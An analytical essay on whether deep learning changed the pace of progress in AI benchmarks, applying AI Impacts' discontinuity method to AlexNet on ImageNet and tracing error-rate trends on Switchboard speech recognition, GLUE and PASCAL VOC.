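The General Language Understanding Evaluation (GLUE) averages scores on nine tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. GLUE came out in spring 2018, when the best score was 68.9. OpenAI's GPT reached 72.8 in June and Google's BERT reached 80.5 in October, compared with about 87 for people.

GPT and BERT were both pretrained on large amounts of ordinary text, GPT by predicting the next word and BERT mainly by filling in missing words. Their developers then adjusted them to each task using its labelled examples. Pretraining matters because labelled examples are scarce in language understanding, while ordinary text needs no labels and is almost unlimited. One GLUE task has only about 2,500 labelled examples for training, roughly a tenth as many as the traffic sign contest.

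However, the model that scored 68.9 was already a neural network. The field therefore went from one kind of deep learning to another in 2018, and GLUE has no earlier scores from older methods. We can use it to measure how much pretraining helped, but not to tell whether deep learning bent the long-run trend in language understanding.

### What goes wrong with a single break date?

Using 2012 as the break date for every field can make a real change harder to see. On TIMIT, deep networks had already lowered the best error rate from 24.4 to 20.5 percent by then. An analyst who assumes a break in 2012 would count this improvement as part of the rate of progress before deep learning, so any later speed-up would look smaller. In chess, 2012 is too early, and the supposed deep learning era would include at least five years in which the leading programs did not use deep learning.

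Deep learning took over at different times in different fields, which also helps separate its effect from that of more general causes. Faster processors and growing interest in AI could have helped many fields at about the same time, whether or not they used deep learning. If these explain the progress, trends should also have bent around 2012 in translation and chess, where the leading programs still used older methods. Each trend should have bent around its field's own takeover date if deep learning was responsible. Chess allows the longest comparison, from 2012 to 2017.

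This comparison can't fully separate the effect of deep learning from that of computing power, because faster processors partly determined when each field could switch. The dates are also subject to selection bias, because researchers adopted deep networks once they began to produce good results, and a first-record date always coincides with some improvement in the record. Repeating the analysis with the majority date is a useful check, because that date depends less on a single result.

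## How is a jump measured in years of progress?

Speech recognition, image recognition and Go switched to deep learning at different times, and their progress is measured in different units. AlexNet's lead of almost ten percentage points can't be compared directly with a gain of a few hundred Elo points. One solution is to convert each sudden gain into the number of years the field would have needed to make it at its previous rate of improvement, assuming that rate was steady.

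AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, has applied this idea to technologies ranging from pyramids to nuclear weapons. It wanted to know how often technologies improve abruptly, as a starting point for judging whether AI will.

### From a record to a number of years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the procedure as it stood in December 2019:

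1. Choose a metric and collect the best known result at each date. For cotton gins, the metric could be how much cotton one worker cleans in a day.
2. Judge whether progress before the point in question was linear (equal gains each year) or exponential (equal percentage gains).
3. Calculate the average yearly rate between the first and last points of that earlier trend.
4. Divide the new gain by this rate.
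5. Subtract the years that have passed since the last point.

AI Impacts gives the example of a metric that has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years ago it stood at 600, and now a new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at that rate. Five of those years have passed, so the development is 95 years ahead of trend.

Because of the last step, catching up doesn't count as a jump. If a field makes no progress for a century and then makes a century's worth at once, the result is zero.

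AI Impacts calls a jump, or "discontinuity", substantial if it is worth at least ten years of progress and large if it is worth at least a hundred. It does not assess points with fewer than two predecessors, since they have no trend to depart from. A researcher then decides whether each jump clearly breaks with an established trend, and labels it "robust" if so. A jump in a noisy or sparse series can be large without being robust, because the earlier data leave the trend too uncertain.

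After a single jump, AI Impacts generally keeps the old trend, but after two fast points in a row it starts a new one. Suppose errors fall by 10 percent a year for four years and by 30 percent a year from then on. Measured on log error, the first fast year is 2.4 years ahead of trend. The second is only 1.3 years ahead, because the first has already raised the average rate, and the third is exactly on the new trend. By then the field is about seven years ahead of its old schedule, but the largest jump measured is 2.4 years. Because the method measures single steps, it suits one-time jumps better than lasting changes in the rate of progress.

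### Working out the figure for AlexNet

AlexNet had exactly two earlier ImageNet winners to compare with, the minimum that the method allows. The table applies the procedure on three scales.

| | Raw error (%) | Log error (base 2) | Reciprocal error (images per mistake) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 winner | 28.2 | 4.82 | 3.55 |
| 2011 winner | 25.8 | 4.69 | 3.88 |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 16.4 | 4.04 | 6.10 |
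| Gain in 2011 (prior rate) | 2.4 | 0.128 | 0.33 |
| Gain in 2012 | 9.4 | 0.654 | 2.22 |
| 2012 gain in years of progress | 3.9 | 5.1 | 6.7 |
| Years ahead of trend | 2.9 | 4.1 | 5.7 |

AlexNet, for instance, cut raw error by 9.4 points, which would have taken 3.9 years at the earlier rate of 2.4 points a year. Subtracting the one year that had passed leaves a jump of 2.9 years. AI Impacts rounds the three results to three, four and six years, so AlexNet does not qualify as a substantial jump. It also calls the shape of the earlier trend "entirely ambiguous".

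AI Impacts' negative verdict is correct by its own definition, but the ten-year threshold makes little sense for such a young contest. To be ten years ahead after one year, a program had to make eleven years' worth of progress. On raw error, that meant a gain of 26.4 points from a starting error of 25.8 percent, so even a program that made no mistakes would have fallen short. On log error, AlexNet would have needed an error rate of 9.7 percent, which no winner achieved until 2014. On reciprocal error, it would have needed 13.3 percent.

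### How much depends on the 2011 result?

AI Impacts normally calculates a trend's slope from its end points instead of fitting a line to all the data, and defends this by saying that a researcher has already chosen a stretch that fits a simple curve. When a trend has only two points, both methods give the same slope, but there is no other data to show whether either point was unusual.

The 2011 result also affects both the earlier rate of progress and the size of AlexNet's gain. If the 2011 winner had done slightly worse, the rate would have been lower and the gain larger. The table shows how many years ahead of trend AlexNet would have been if the 2011 error rate had been one percentage point lower or higher.

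| 2011 error rate (%) | Raw error | Log error | Reciprocal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.8 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 25.8 (actual) | 2.9 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| 26.8 | 6.4 | 8.6 | 11.8 |

A one-point change more than doubles the estimate in one direction and roughly halves it in the other. In one case, it takes AlexNet over the ten-year threshold. If the 2011 winner had matched the 2010 score, the prior rate would have been zero and the method would have produced no estimate.

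Differences of this size are plausible. The organisers' 99.9 percent confidence interval for the 2012 runner-up, which scored close to the 2011 winner, runs from 25.7 to 26.7 percent, so the choice of test photographs alone could shift a score by about half a point. Half a point more in 2011 would put AlexNet about 4, 6 or 8 years ahead, depending on the scale. If the categories introduced in 2011 were slightly easier or harder than the ones they replaced, an unknown part of the 2.4-point gain also reflects the change in the test.

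Nearly all the uncertainty about the number of years comes from the prior rate, because the size of AlexNet's gain is well established. In the official results from ImageNet (2012), a version trained on extra photographs got 15.3 percent wrong. Using that figure adds roughly half a year to the jump on raw error and a little over a year on reciprocal error. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017) reports that AlexNet had an error rate of 17.0 percent on the 2010 test, compared with 28.2 percent for that year's winner, so an unusually easy test in 2012 can't explain the jump.

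### Jumps in other technologies

AlexNet's three to six years can be compared with the jumps found in the wider project, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), which covers 38 trends. Twenty of the trends contain at least one substantial jump. The 88 substantial jumps came from 63 events, since one event can advance several metrics at once. One of them came from the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, which was 2,085 years ahead of the trend in the speed of short messages, because ships had carried them until then.

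Most of these jumps occurred in trends too unclear for a jump to be surprising. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) counts only ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once. They include nuclear weapons, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the Paris Gun, a German cannon of the First World War that fired shells 25 miles into the air. About 1.4 percent of new data points in a trend were large, robust jumps.

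The project looked at two AI trends, ImageNet and chess, and found no substantial jump in either, although the best chess program was four years ahead of trend in 2008. Grace points out that two trends aren't very many.

What happened after a jump varied greatly.

| Event | Years ahead of trend | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Over 1,000 | Four record-breaking pyramids within about a century, then no taller structure for nearly 4,000 years |
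| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | About 400 | No larger ship for about 40 years |
| Fairey Delta 2 aircraft, 1956 | 19 | Speed records rose by 129 mph a year, up from 16 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | 140 | The highest working temperature rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, up from 0.41 |

The *Great Eastern* is close to a pure level shift, or even a jump followed by a plateau, while the aircraft and the superconductor marked the start of much faster progress.

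### Do jumps lead to faster progress?

Grace found that the second pattern was common. Of the 38 trends, 15 had at least one fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those 15, such a change coincided with a jump. Twenty trends had a substantial jump, so 70 percent of the trends with jumps also changed pace at a jump. At most one of the 18 trends without a substantial jump changed pace sharply.

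If the link is real, a jump is a sign that more fast progress may follow. For AlexNet, this would make a change in slope more likely than the size of the jump alone suggests, and a forecaster in 2012 should have been wary of assuming that errors would go back to falling by about a tenth a year.

Grace calls the finding "a quick observation" that needs checking before anyone relies on it, and adds that nobody measured the changes carefully, so the counts may be slightly wrong. The figures also apply to whole trends, and the 20 trends contain 88 jumps between them, so the chance that any particular jump begins a faster period may be well below 70 percent. AlexNet falls short of the threshold that defines these jumps, so it is not strictly in the group Grace studied.

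Part of the link between jumps and changes of slope could come from the method itself. If a field permanently speeds up and its record has one point a year, the first fast year counts as a ten-year jump when the new pace is more than eleven times the old one. When the points are five years apart, a pace just over three times the old one is enough, because five years at triple speed bring fifteen years' worth of progress, ten more than the old pace would have brought. A sparse record can therefore make an ordinary change of slope look like a jump.

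The same arithmetic works in the opposite direction for ImageNet, which has yearly results. Measured in log error, AlexNet's gain was about five times the earlier yearly rate. Even if the field had kept up that pace permanently, no single year would have produced a ten-year jump. The lack of a substantial jump in 2012 is therefore compatible with a large and lasting acceleration.

### The role of judgement

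Researchers at AI Impacts judge by eye where a trend begins and what shape it has. They expect linear or exponential growth unless the data clearly show something else, and they favour exponential when in doubt. The choice of shape can change the result by hundreds of years. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years early if ship sizes had been growing exponentially. But Grace notes that a hyperbola better fits the sizes of Royal Navy ships, which are used because records of all ships are missing. That hyperbola would have reached infinite ship size in the late 1860s, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead of it.

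*Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, Nuño Sempere's independent investigation of some of the same questions, puts the ship about 40 years ahead, because no passenger ship was longer until 1899. This figure measures how long the record stood, and it uses length instead of weight or capacity. For the time needed to travel around the world, Sempere found that Yuri Gagarin's 1961 orbit was one year ahead of trend on a linear scale and 27.5 years ahead on a logarithmic one, a much wider gap than that between AlexNet's three figures.

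Grace acknowledges that the methods involve many judgements and expects further work to change numerous details, but would be surprised if the list of ten large, robust events gained or lost more than three entries. Grace also argues that small ambiguities rarely matter when the question is about very large effects. That defence is reasonable for nuclear weapons, which were some 7,000 years ahead of earlier explosives, but it doesn't help with AlexNet, where a factor of two or three determines whether the jump counts as substantial.

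The robust label can't help there either. It removes jumps that might be artefacts of a poor record. In *a prior for technological discontinuities*, Sempere complains that this also filters out jumps that probably happened but left unclear data, such as the fall in book prices after the invention of the printing press. A two-year-old contest also has too poor a record, because two years is too short to establish a trend, so even a much better program than AlexNet might not have earned the label.

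### Trends chosen for their jumps

AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of abrupt progress, partly by asking on Facebook and Quora and by offering a reward, and studied those for which it could find data. It warns that this method skews the collection heavily towards large jumps, and treats its results as only a loose upper limit on how common such jumps are in similar technologies.

Sempere tried to avoid this problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors were presumably not looking for jumps. Twelve of the technologies, or 24 percent, seemed to show a big jump. Sempere guesses that a third of the twelve would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would reduce the share to 8 percent. In AI Impacts' own collection, 32 percent of the trends passed. Sempere's sample is fairer but the measurements are rougher, since Sempere mostly read the Wikipedia article on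 each technology and made a personal judgement. In a reply, the AI Impacts side stressed that the 32 percent applies only to strong candidates that had already passed an initial check.

The collection may contain too many jumps followed by rapid progress, because people are more likely to remember and suggest an invention that transformed its field than one that led nowhere. This weakens the evidence for a link between jumps and faster progress. It doesn't affect the calculation for AlexNet, which uses only ImageNet's own record.

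### Using what happened next

A trend that was ambiguous at the time may become clearer later. Korzekwa (2020), in *Description vs simulated prediction*, distinguishes how progress happened from how well a forecaster would have predicted it, using steamships as an example. When aeroplanes first crossed the Atlantic, ships' crossing times could have been improving either linearly or exponentially. Later voyages showed the trend was linear, so ships would have needed about 500 years to match the first flight. A forecaster who had assumed exponential progress would have been wrong by much less.

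AI Impacts mainly aims to describe what happened. Korzekwa gives several reasons for this aim, including that it makes technologies easier to compare and avoids guessing what an imaginary forecaster would have believed. Under this approach, analysts can legitimately use evidence that appeared with the jump or after it.

The runner-up to AlexNet in 2012 still used the older methods, so its error rate of 26.2 percent shows how far those methods had come by then. The older methods' error rate had fallen from 28.2 percent in 2010, or one percentage point a year. At that pace, they would have needed about 10 more years to reach AlexNet's 16.4 percent if progress is measured in raw error, 13 if it is measured in log error, and 17 if it is measured in reciprocal error.

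These figures are about three times as high as AI Impacts', and they also have a weakness. The 2012 runner-up did slightly worse than the 2011 winner, but the organisers changed some categories again in 2012, so the older methods may have faced a harder test instead of slowing down. However, AI Impacts' lower figures assume that the older methods would have gained another 2.4 points in 2012, and no team using those methods gained that much.

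## Did the speech recognition curve bend?

The longest record in speech recognition comes from telephone conversations. The Switchboard corpus contains more than 2,900 calls in which about 550 Americans talked to strangers on a set topic. Its creators intended it for identifying speakers, but *Automatic Transcription of Conversational Telephone Speech* (Hain, Woodland and colleagues, 2003) explains that it became the main source of data for transcribing casual speech. Casual speech is hard to transcribe because people hesitate, restart sentences and swallow words.

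NIST, the US standards institute, ran regular contests on such calls. For the March 2000 contest, it chose 40 "sides", each one speaker's half of a call, from Switchboard and another 40 from CallHome, a collection of calls to friends and relatives. Researchers still report results on the 40 Switchboard sides, which contain about 21,000 words. The "Switchboard record" usually means the lowest word error rate on those sides.

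### Inside the older recognisers

A recogniser of that period described the sound every 10 milliseconds with 39 numbers. It used a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a chain of states that can't be observed directly. Each state stood for part of a speech sound between particular neighbouring sounds, since a "t" after "s" sounds different from a "t" before "r". Similar states shared their parameters, which left about 6,000 distinct states.

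For each state, a Gaussian mixture (a weighted sum of bell curves) estimated how likely that state was to produce the 39 numbers. A pronunciation dictionary linked sounds to words, and a language model estimated how likely each word was after the previous two or three. The program then searched for the word sequence with the best combined score.

The winning systems went through this process several times. *CU-HTK April 2002 Switchboard System* (Woodland, Evermann and colleagues, 2002) lists the stages of Cambridge University's entry. The system used a rough first transcript, with an error rate of 31.7 percent, only to estimate the length of each speaker's vocal tract. Better models then lowered the error rate to 20.1 percent, and adapting them to each speaker's voice lowered it to 18.5 percent. Finally, the system combined the outputs of six sets of models, in effect by voting on each word,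 which brought the error rate to 16.4 percent. The whole process took 320 times as long as the speech, or almost 27 hours for a five-minute recording.

### From 78 percent to 16

The first published error rate on Switchboard was about 78 percent, in work that was mainly about identifying speakers and topics. Language Log's *Human parity in conversational speech recognition* (2016) quotes a 1995 abstract in which one team reports cutting its error rate from around 70 percent to around 50. The best system in NIST's April 1995 contest had an error rate of 43 percent. Five years later, Cambridge won with 19.3 percent on the Switchboard part of the test.

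Much of that apparent progress came from easier calls. *New Features in the CU-HTK System for Transcription of Conversational Telephone Speech* (Hain, Woodland and colleagues) reports that the winning system, from Cambridge, had an error rate of 32.5 percent on the Switchboard-type calls in the 1998 test. The team suggests that the 2000 recordings were clearer and their speakers less hesitant. The official results from NIST (2000) also include Dragon's unchanged 1998 system. Its error rate across both halves of the new test was 30.0 percent, about the same as those of the new systems from AT&T, BBN and SRI, which ranged from 29.0 to 30.2 percent. Only Cambridge's system, at 25.4 percent, was clearly better.

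Comparing results on the same calls avoids this problem. Cambridge's error rate on the 1998 test fell from 39.5 percent in September 1998 to 35.0 in March 2000, a cut of nearly 8 percent a year. On the Switchboard sides of the 2000 test, it fell from 19.3 percent to 18.3 in 2001 and 16.4 in 2002, again nearly 8 percent a year. By 2002 the team was using these sides to develop its system, which may have lowered the 2002 figure a little.

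After 2002 the series has a long gap, because NIST's later telephone contests used new calls. Two results show roughly where the record stood when deep learning arrived. Hinton and colleagues report that Microsoft's 2011 network scored 16.1 percent on the Switchboard sides. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), by a team at IBM, states that error rates "just a few years ago were 14%". It gives no year for that figure, so the 2011 record was probably between 14 and 16.1 percent.

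### A third fewer errors, but hardly a new record

Microsoft's result is the best-known sign of a break in speech recognition. *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Seide, Li and Yu, 2011) compared a deep network with Gaussian mixtures on calls from Fisher, a later and larger collection. The deep network reduced the error rate from 27.4 percent to 18.5 percent, a relative reduction of about a third. The same kind of network had previously reduced errors by only 16 percent.

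The network replaced only the Gaussian mixtures. Each mixture had modelled the sounds of one state, whereas the network gave a probability for every state at once. A hidden Markov model uses the probability of the sound given the state, but the network gave the probability of the state given the sound, so the program divided each output by how common that state was.

This was a matched comparison, in which the two systems differed mainly in the part under test, so it was the right way to measure how much better a deep network is than Gaussian mixtures. At Cambridge's earlier pace of 8 percent a year, a gain of this size would have taken almost five years.

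But Seide and colleagues ran both systems in a single pass, without adapting them to individual speakers, while the record holders did much more. On the Fisher calls, the network only matched an older multi-stage system, though it used far less training data. On the Switchboard sides, its 16.1 percent error rate was barely better than Cambridge's 16.4 percent from nine years before. The deep network was far simpler and faster to run, which mattered to engineers, but a graph of records would show almost no change in 2011.

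Constantin's conclusion that speech recognition performance jumped in 2011 therefore fits the matched comparison but not the record. The EFF tables can't show this difference because they start with the deep network.

The record fell later, once laboratories had rebuilt the extra stages around deep networks. By 2013 the gain over Gaussian mixtures in speaker-independent recognition had grown to more than 40 percent, according to the summary of Seide's talk *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2013). *The IBM 2015 English conversational telephone speech recognition system* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) then reported 8.0 percent, which was 23 percent better than IBM's previous best, so that must have been about 10.4 percent. A year later IBM reached 6.6 percent, according to *The IBM 2016 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System*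 (Saon, Sercu and colleagues, 2016).

Microsoft reached 5.9 percent in October 2016 with a system described in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016). Training one of the system's networks on 2,000 hours of speech instead of 300 lowered that network's error rate from 10.0 percent to 8.6. By then, language models also used neural networks, which could take account of more than the last few words. Adding them cut the full system's error rate by a fifth, from 7.4 percent to 5.9. The fall after 2011 therefore came from several successive improvements, beginning with the original network.

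### Did progress jump, speed up or restart?

The table gives the pace in each period.

| Period | Error rate (%) | Errors cut per year | Yearly fall in log error (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2000, different calls | 43 to 19.3 or 32.5 | 6–15% | 0.08–0.23 |
| 1998–2000, both parts of the 1998 test | 39.5 to 35.0 | 8% | 0.12 |
| 2000–2002 | 19.3 to 16.4 | 8% | 0.12 |
| 2002–2011 | 16.4 to 14–16.1 | 0–2% | 0.00–0.03 |
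| 2011–2015 | 14–16.1 to 8.0 | 13–16% | 0.20–0.25 |
| 2015–2017 | 8.0 to 5.5 | 17% | 0.27 |
| 2017–2022 | 5.5 to 4.3 | 5% | 0.07 |

The curve did bend. The record error rate fell quickly for about six years, whereas a level shift would have produced one good year and then a return to the old pace. Progress was at least seven times as fast as during the plateau and roughly twice as fast as in the years before it.

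If the error rate had kept falling by 8 percent a year after 2002, it would have reached 7.9 percent in 2011 and 4.8 percent in March 2017. The actual rate in 2011 was about twice the projected rate, which put the field seven to nine years behind the trend. By March 2017, IBM's record of 5.5 percent was less than two years behind it. Extending the plateau from 2011 onward would have given a forecast of at least 12.7 percent for 2017, more than twice the actual rate.

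The speech recognition curve is best described as restarting and catching up. Progress resumed at about twice its old rate, brought performance almost back to the 1998 to 2002 trend line, and then slowed. Deep learning did not take performance beyond that line.

That last claim depends on a prior rate measured at only one laboratory over less than four years. If the sustainable pace was 5 percent a year, the forecast for 2017 would have been 7.6 percent, and the actual record would have been about six years ahead. The break-even rate is about 7 percent. Results from the 1990s range from 6 to 15 percent, so they don't show whether the sustainable pace was above or below it. The acceleration after 2011 doesn't depend on which prior rate is used.

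Any bend might, however, depend on the test. IBM's team points out that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers also appear in the training data, some in as many as eight other conversations, and that its networks are very good at memorising speech patterns. Older systems were also trained on Switchboard, but may have benefited less from familiar voices.

Two other sets of calls suggest that overuse of the Switchboard test explains little of the improvement. From 2000 to 2017, the best systems' error rate on CallHome fell from 31.4 percent to 10.3 percent, a factor of 3.0, compared with 3.5 on Switchboard. IBM also tested a single network on the calls from NIST's 2002 contest, which researchers had not used for more than a decade. The network's error rate was 10.7 percent, 55 percent below the 23.9 percent with which Cambridge had won the contest. On the Switchboard sides, its error rate was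 7.2 percent, 56 percent below Cambridge's 2002 result.

### Why was there a plateau?

One possible reason is that people stopped competing. NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* lists telephone speech among its tests up to autumn 2004. The contests of 2005, 2006, 2007 and 2009 covered only meetings, with several people recorded in a room. NIST gives no reason for the change, but funding in this field had long been linked to contests. Church and Hestness (2019) recall in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* that Charles Wayne restarted US funding in the mid-1980s by emphasising evaluation, and that no other kind of programme could have been funded then.

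If teams moved on to transcribing meetings, the record on telephone speech could have stood still even though the methods were improving. Some of the rapid progress after 2011 would then be due to renewed attention. We can't tell from the records alone whether progress stalled because the problem was too hard or because nobody was working on it.

There are also signs that the older method was approaching its limits. Hain and colleagues found that tripling the training data from 20 hours lowered the error rate by more than four percentage points, but tripling it again lowered it by only 1.6 points. The older multi-stage system that Hinton and colleagues cite for comparison was trained on about 2,000 hours, seven times as much as Cambridge's 2002 system, yet its error rate on the Switchboard sides was slightly worse, at 17.1 percent. The two systems came from different teams, so this comparison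 is suggestive at best.

The end of the contests can explain at most part of the plateau. Telephone contests continued for more than two years after Cambridge's 16.4 percent, so they were absent for at most seven of the nine flat years. Renewed attention also can't explain the matched comparison of 2011, in which the same researchers ran both methods on the same test. A reasonable reading is that the lack of contests made the plateau look flatter and longer, while deep networks removed a real obstacle.

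### The last few percent

Xiong and colleagues announced in 2016 that their system had reached human parity. They had slipped the test recordings into a weekly batch for a commercial transcription firm, where one person typed each passage and a second corrected it. The transcribers had an error rate of 5.9 percent, and the system made about a dozen fewer errors. IBM's team then hired three transcribers, who listened to the audio several times, and a fourth to check their work. The best of the three had an error rate of 5.1 percent, so IBM did not claim parity for its own system, which had an error rate of 5.5 percent.

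The dispute has little bearing on whether progress changed pace, but it makes the error rates at the end of the curve harder to interpret. If careful professionals disagree with the official transcript on one word in twenty, some of the remaining "errors" may be mistakes in the transcript.

*Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* confirmed this. Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022), at the speech company Mod9, hired a linguist to check the official transcript against the audio. Most of the changes concerned contractions. NIST's software had turned every "I'm" into "I am", which could make one mistake count twice. The researchers also stopped penalising systems for leaving out sounds such as "uh-huh". These changes cut the record-holding IBM system's error rate from 4.3 percent to 2.3 percent. Two commercial services using human transcribers had error rates of 4.3 and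 4.8 percent on the corrected test, so the IBM system was by then much more accurate than ordinary paid transcription.

Nearly half the errors behind the official record therefore came from the transcript and the scoring rules. These errors make the slowdown after 2017 look worse than it was. If we crudely correct for them by subtracting two points from each record, errors fall by about 8 percent a year from 2017 to 2022, instead of 5 percent. The correction should probably be larger for the weaker system of 2017, which would lower that 8 percent figure. Either way, errors fell much more slowly than between 2015 and 2017, when the corrected rate would be 24 percent a year.

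Later records improved in small steps. The volunteer list *wer are we* lists word error rates of 5.1 percent in September 2017, 5.0 percent that December and 4.9 percent in April 2020. Wizwand, an undated leaderboard, gives 4.3 percent as the best result, which Faria and colleagues also treated as the record in 2022.

The original test leaves the systems of 2026 almost no room to improve. A program that transcribed every word correctly would probably still have an error rate close to 2 percent, and a tenth of a point is only about 21 words from 40 speakers. The corrected version leaves more room. In early 2022 it still separated Microsoft's commercial service, at 4.5 percent, from Amazon's at 5.0 and Google's at 6.4, though the best research system had already made most of the improvement the test can measure.

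A low score on Switchboard would also be little evidence of accuracy on conversation in general. *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved* (2017) notes that each Switchboard speaker has a separate microphone, that nearly all of them are American and that there is little background noise. CallHome separates its speakers just as cleanly, yet the 2020 entry on *wer are we* still had an error rate of 9.5 percent on it, almost twice the rate on Switchboard.

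## Did the image recognition curve bend?

ImageNet, the best-known test of image recognition, had only two contests before deep learning arrived, while speech recognition had well over a decade of results. ImageNet's record after 2012 is fuller, and the table lists every winner. Results up to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues, and later ones come from the organisers' final slides, *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017). In the last column, a fall of 1 would mean that errors halved in a year.

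| Year | Winner | Method | Top-5 error (%) | Fall in log error (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | Hand-designed descriptions, support vector machine | 28.2 | – |
| 2011 | XRCE | Fisher vectors, support vector machines | 25.8 | 0.13 |
| 2012 | SuperVision (AlexNet) | Average of five convolutional networks | 16.4 | 0.65 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | Average of several convolutional networks | 11.7 | 0.49 |
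| 2014 | GoogLeNet | Deeper and wider network | 6.7 | 0.80 |
| 2015 | MSRA | Residual networks, up to 152 layers | 3.6 | 0.90 |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | Combination of deep networks | 3.0 | 0.26 |
| 2017 | WMW | Squeeze-and-excitation networks | 2.25 | 0.42 |

A Fisher vector records how the patches in one picture differ from a statistical model of patches in general. Every winner from 2012 on used convolutional networks, but their designs kept changing. MSRA, a Microsoft team, added shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it, so the layer only has to learn a correction to that input. These shortcuts made very deep networks practical to train. The 2017 winner's network learned to strengthen or weaken its features for each picture.

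AlexNet made 2012 famous, yet errors fell by a larger proportion in both 2014 and 2015. (The EFF tables imply an error rate of about 7.4 percent for 2014, close to the runner-up's score, which moves part of that year's gain into 2015.)

### A steeper slope, measured from a short baseline

From AlexNet's result to the last contest, log error fell by an average of 0.57 a year, so about a third of the remaining errors disappeared each year. Before AlexNet, log error fell by 0.13 a year, or 9 percent of errors. Progress was about four and a half times as fast after 2012, even without counting AlexNet's own improvement.

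The ImageNet curve bent, and the faster yearly improvement after AlexNet mattered more than the initial jump. If AlexNet had caused only a level shift, with errors then going back to falling by 9 percent a year, the 2017 winner would have got 10.5 percent of the images wrong, almost five times the actual figure.

How sharply the curve bent depends heavily on the 2011 result. If that year's winning error rate had been one percentage point lower, the later pace of improvement would have been three times the earlier one. If it had been one point higher, the later pace would have been nearly eight times the earlier one. But no plausible inaccuracy in the 2011 result could remove the bend, because the two paces would match only if the winning error rate had been 19 percent.

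The change of categories in 2011 doesn't seem to have distorted that year's result much. Krizhevsky and colleagues report that the older methods' best published error rate on the unchanged 2010 test was 25.7 percent, achieved by the team that won in 2011. The drop from 28.2 percent was therefore almost the same on both tests.

The older methods also seem to have kept improving in 2012, although their official results suggest otherwise. In notes on ImageNet's results page, the Amsterdam team reports an error rate about 8 percent lower than its 2011 system's on the same validation images, and the XRCE team reports a gain of about 2 percent from better training. But in the contest, XRCE's error rate rose from 25.8 to 27.1 percent, and Amsterdam's fell by only 5 percent, from 31.0 to 29.6. The most likely explanation is that the 2012 test was slightly harder. If so, the older methods were still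 improving, perhaps by as much as 8 percent a year, and comparing AlexNet's error rate with the 2011 winner's slightly understates how much better AlexNet was.

### The rest of the field

The best teams using older methods finished close together in 2012. Tokyo's ISI team came second with an error rate of 26.2 percent, followed by Oxford with 27.0 and XRCE with 27.1. ISI entered four versions of its system, which combined the same kinds of image features in different ways, and their error rates differed by less than a percentage point. A single network of AlexNet's type had an error rate of 18.2 percent, so most of AlexNet's lead didn't depend on averaging five networks.

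The test images stayed the same from 2012 to 2014, so individual teams can be compared across years. Oxford's error rate fell from 27.0 percent to 15.2 in 2013 and 7.3 in 2014. Amsterdam's fell from 29.6 percent to 14.3 in the first year. The Tokyo group improved only to 24.4. The median team's error rate fell from 27 percent to about 18, and the gap between first and second place shrank from almost ten points to just over one. By then AlexNet's result was no longer an outlier, as one would expect if its advantage came from a method that others could copy.

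The pattern was different in a second ImageNet task, in which a program must also draw a box around the object it names. The winner's error rate fell from 42.5 percent in 2011 to 34.2 percent in 2012, when AlexNet won, and then to about 30 percent in 2013 and about 25 percent in 2014. The largest drop came in 2015, three years after deep learning took over, when a newer generation of deep networks cut the error rate to 9 percent.

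### PASCAL VOC

The PASCAL Visual Object Classes contest, or VOC, ran from 2005 to 2012, so it covers more of the period before deep learning than ImageNet does. Its early years don't form a usable series, because the dataset changed each year and the number of classes grew from 4 to 20, as *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Dataset and Challenge* (Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues) describes. From 2009 the organisers kept the old pictures and added new ones. *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge* (Everingham, Eslami and colleagues) could therefore report scores for all entries from 2009 to 2012 on the same test images. That gives three yearly changes before deep learning, compared with ImageNet's one.

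VOC uses average precision instead of an error rate. A program ranks its answers by confidence, and the score summarises the share that are right as it goes down the list and finds more of the real objects. A perfect program scores 100. In classification, a program decides whether a picture contains an object such as a bicycle. In detection, it must also draw a box around each bicycle, and a box counts only if it overlaps the true box closely enough.

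Classification improved for all 20 classes between 2009 and 2012, though not in every year. Researchers then applied networks trained on ImageNet to the VOC pictures and got what Everingham and colleagues call "impressive performance improvements". This suggests a jump on top of an existing upward trend. The contest had ended by then, so no official yearly results show whether the rate of improvement also changed.

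Progress in object detection had been slowing. For most of the period, teams built on the deformable part model, which compares an image with a coarse template of the whole object and finer templates of its parts, whose positions can shift slightly. Grace notes that progress was slow in 2011, when scores for some objects fell.

Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, write that detection had "plateaued in the last few years". They were introducing a new method, so they had a reason to stress the plateau. The contest organisers describe a gradual rise for most classes, though this rise was weaker than in classification. A marked slowdown fits both accounts better than a complete stop.

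Girshick and colleagues' method, R-CNN, scored 53.3 on the 2012 test, more than 30 percent above the previous best, which was therefore at most 41. R-CNN proposed regions that might contain an object, as the older systems did, and used a convolutional network to describe each one. VOC had only 11,540 labelled pictures for training and validation, so the researchers first trained the network on a larger dataset and then adjusted it to VOC. This need for a network already trained on a large collection of labelled images helps explain why detection changed a year after classification.

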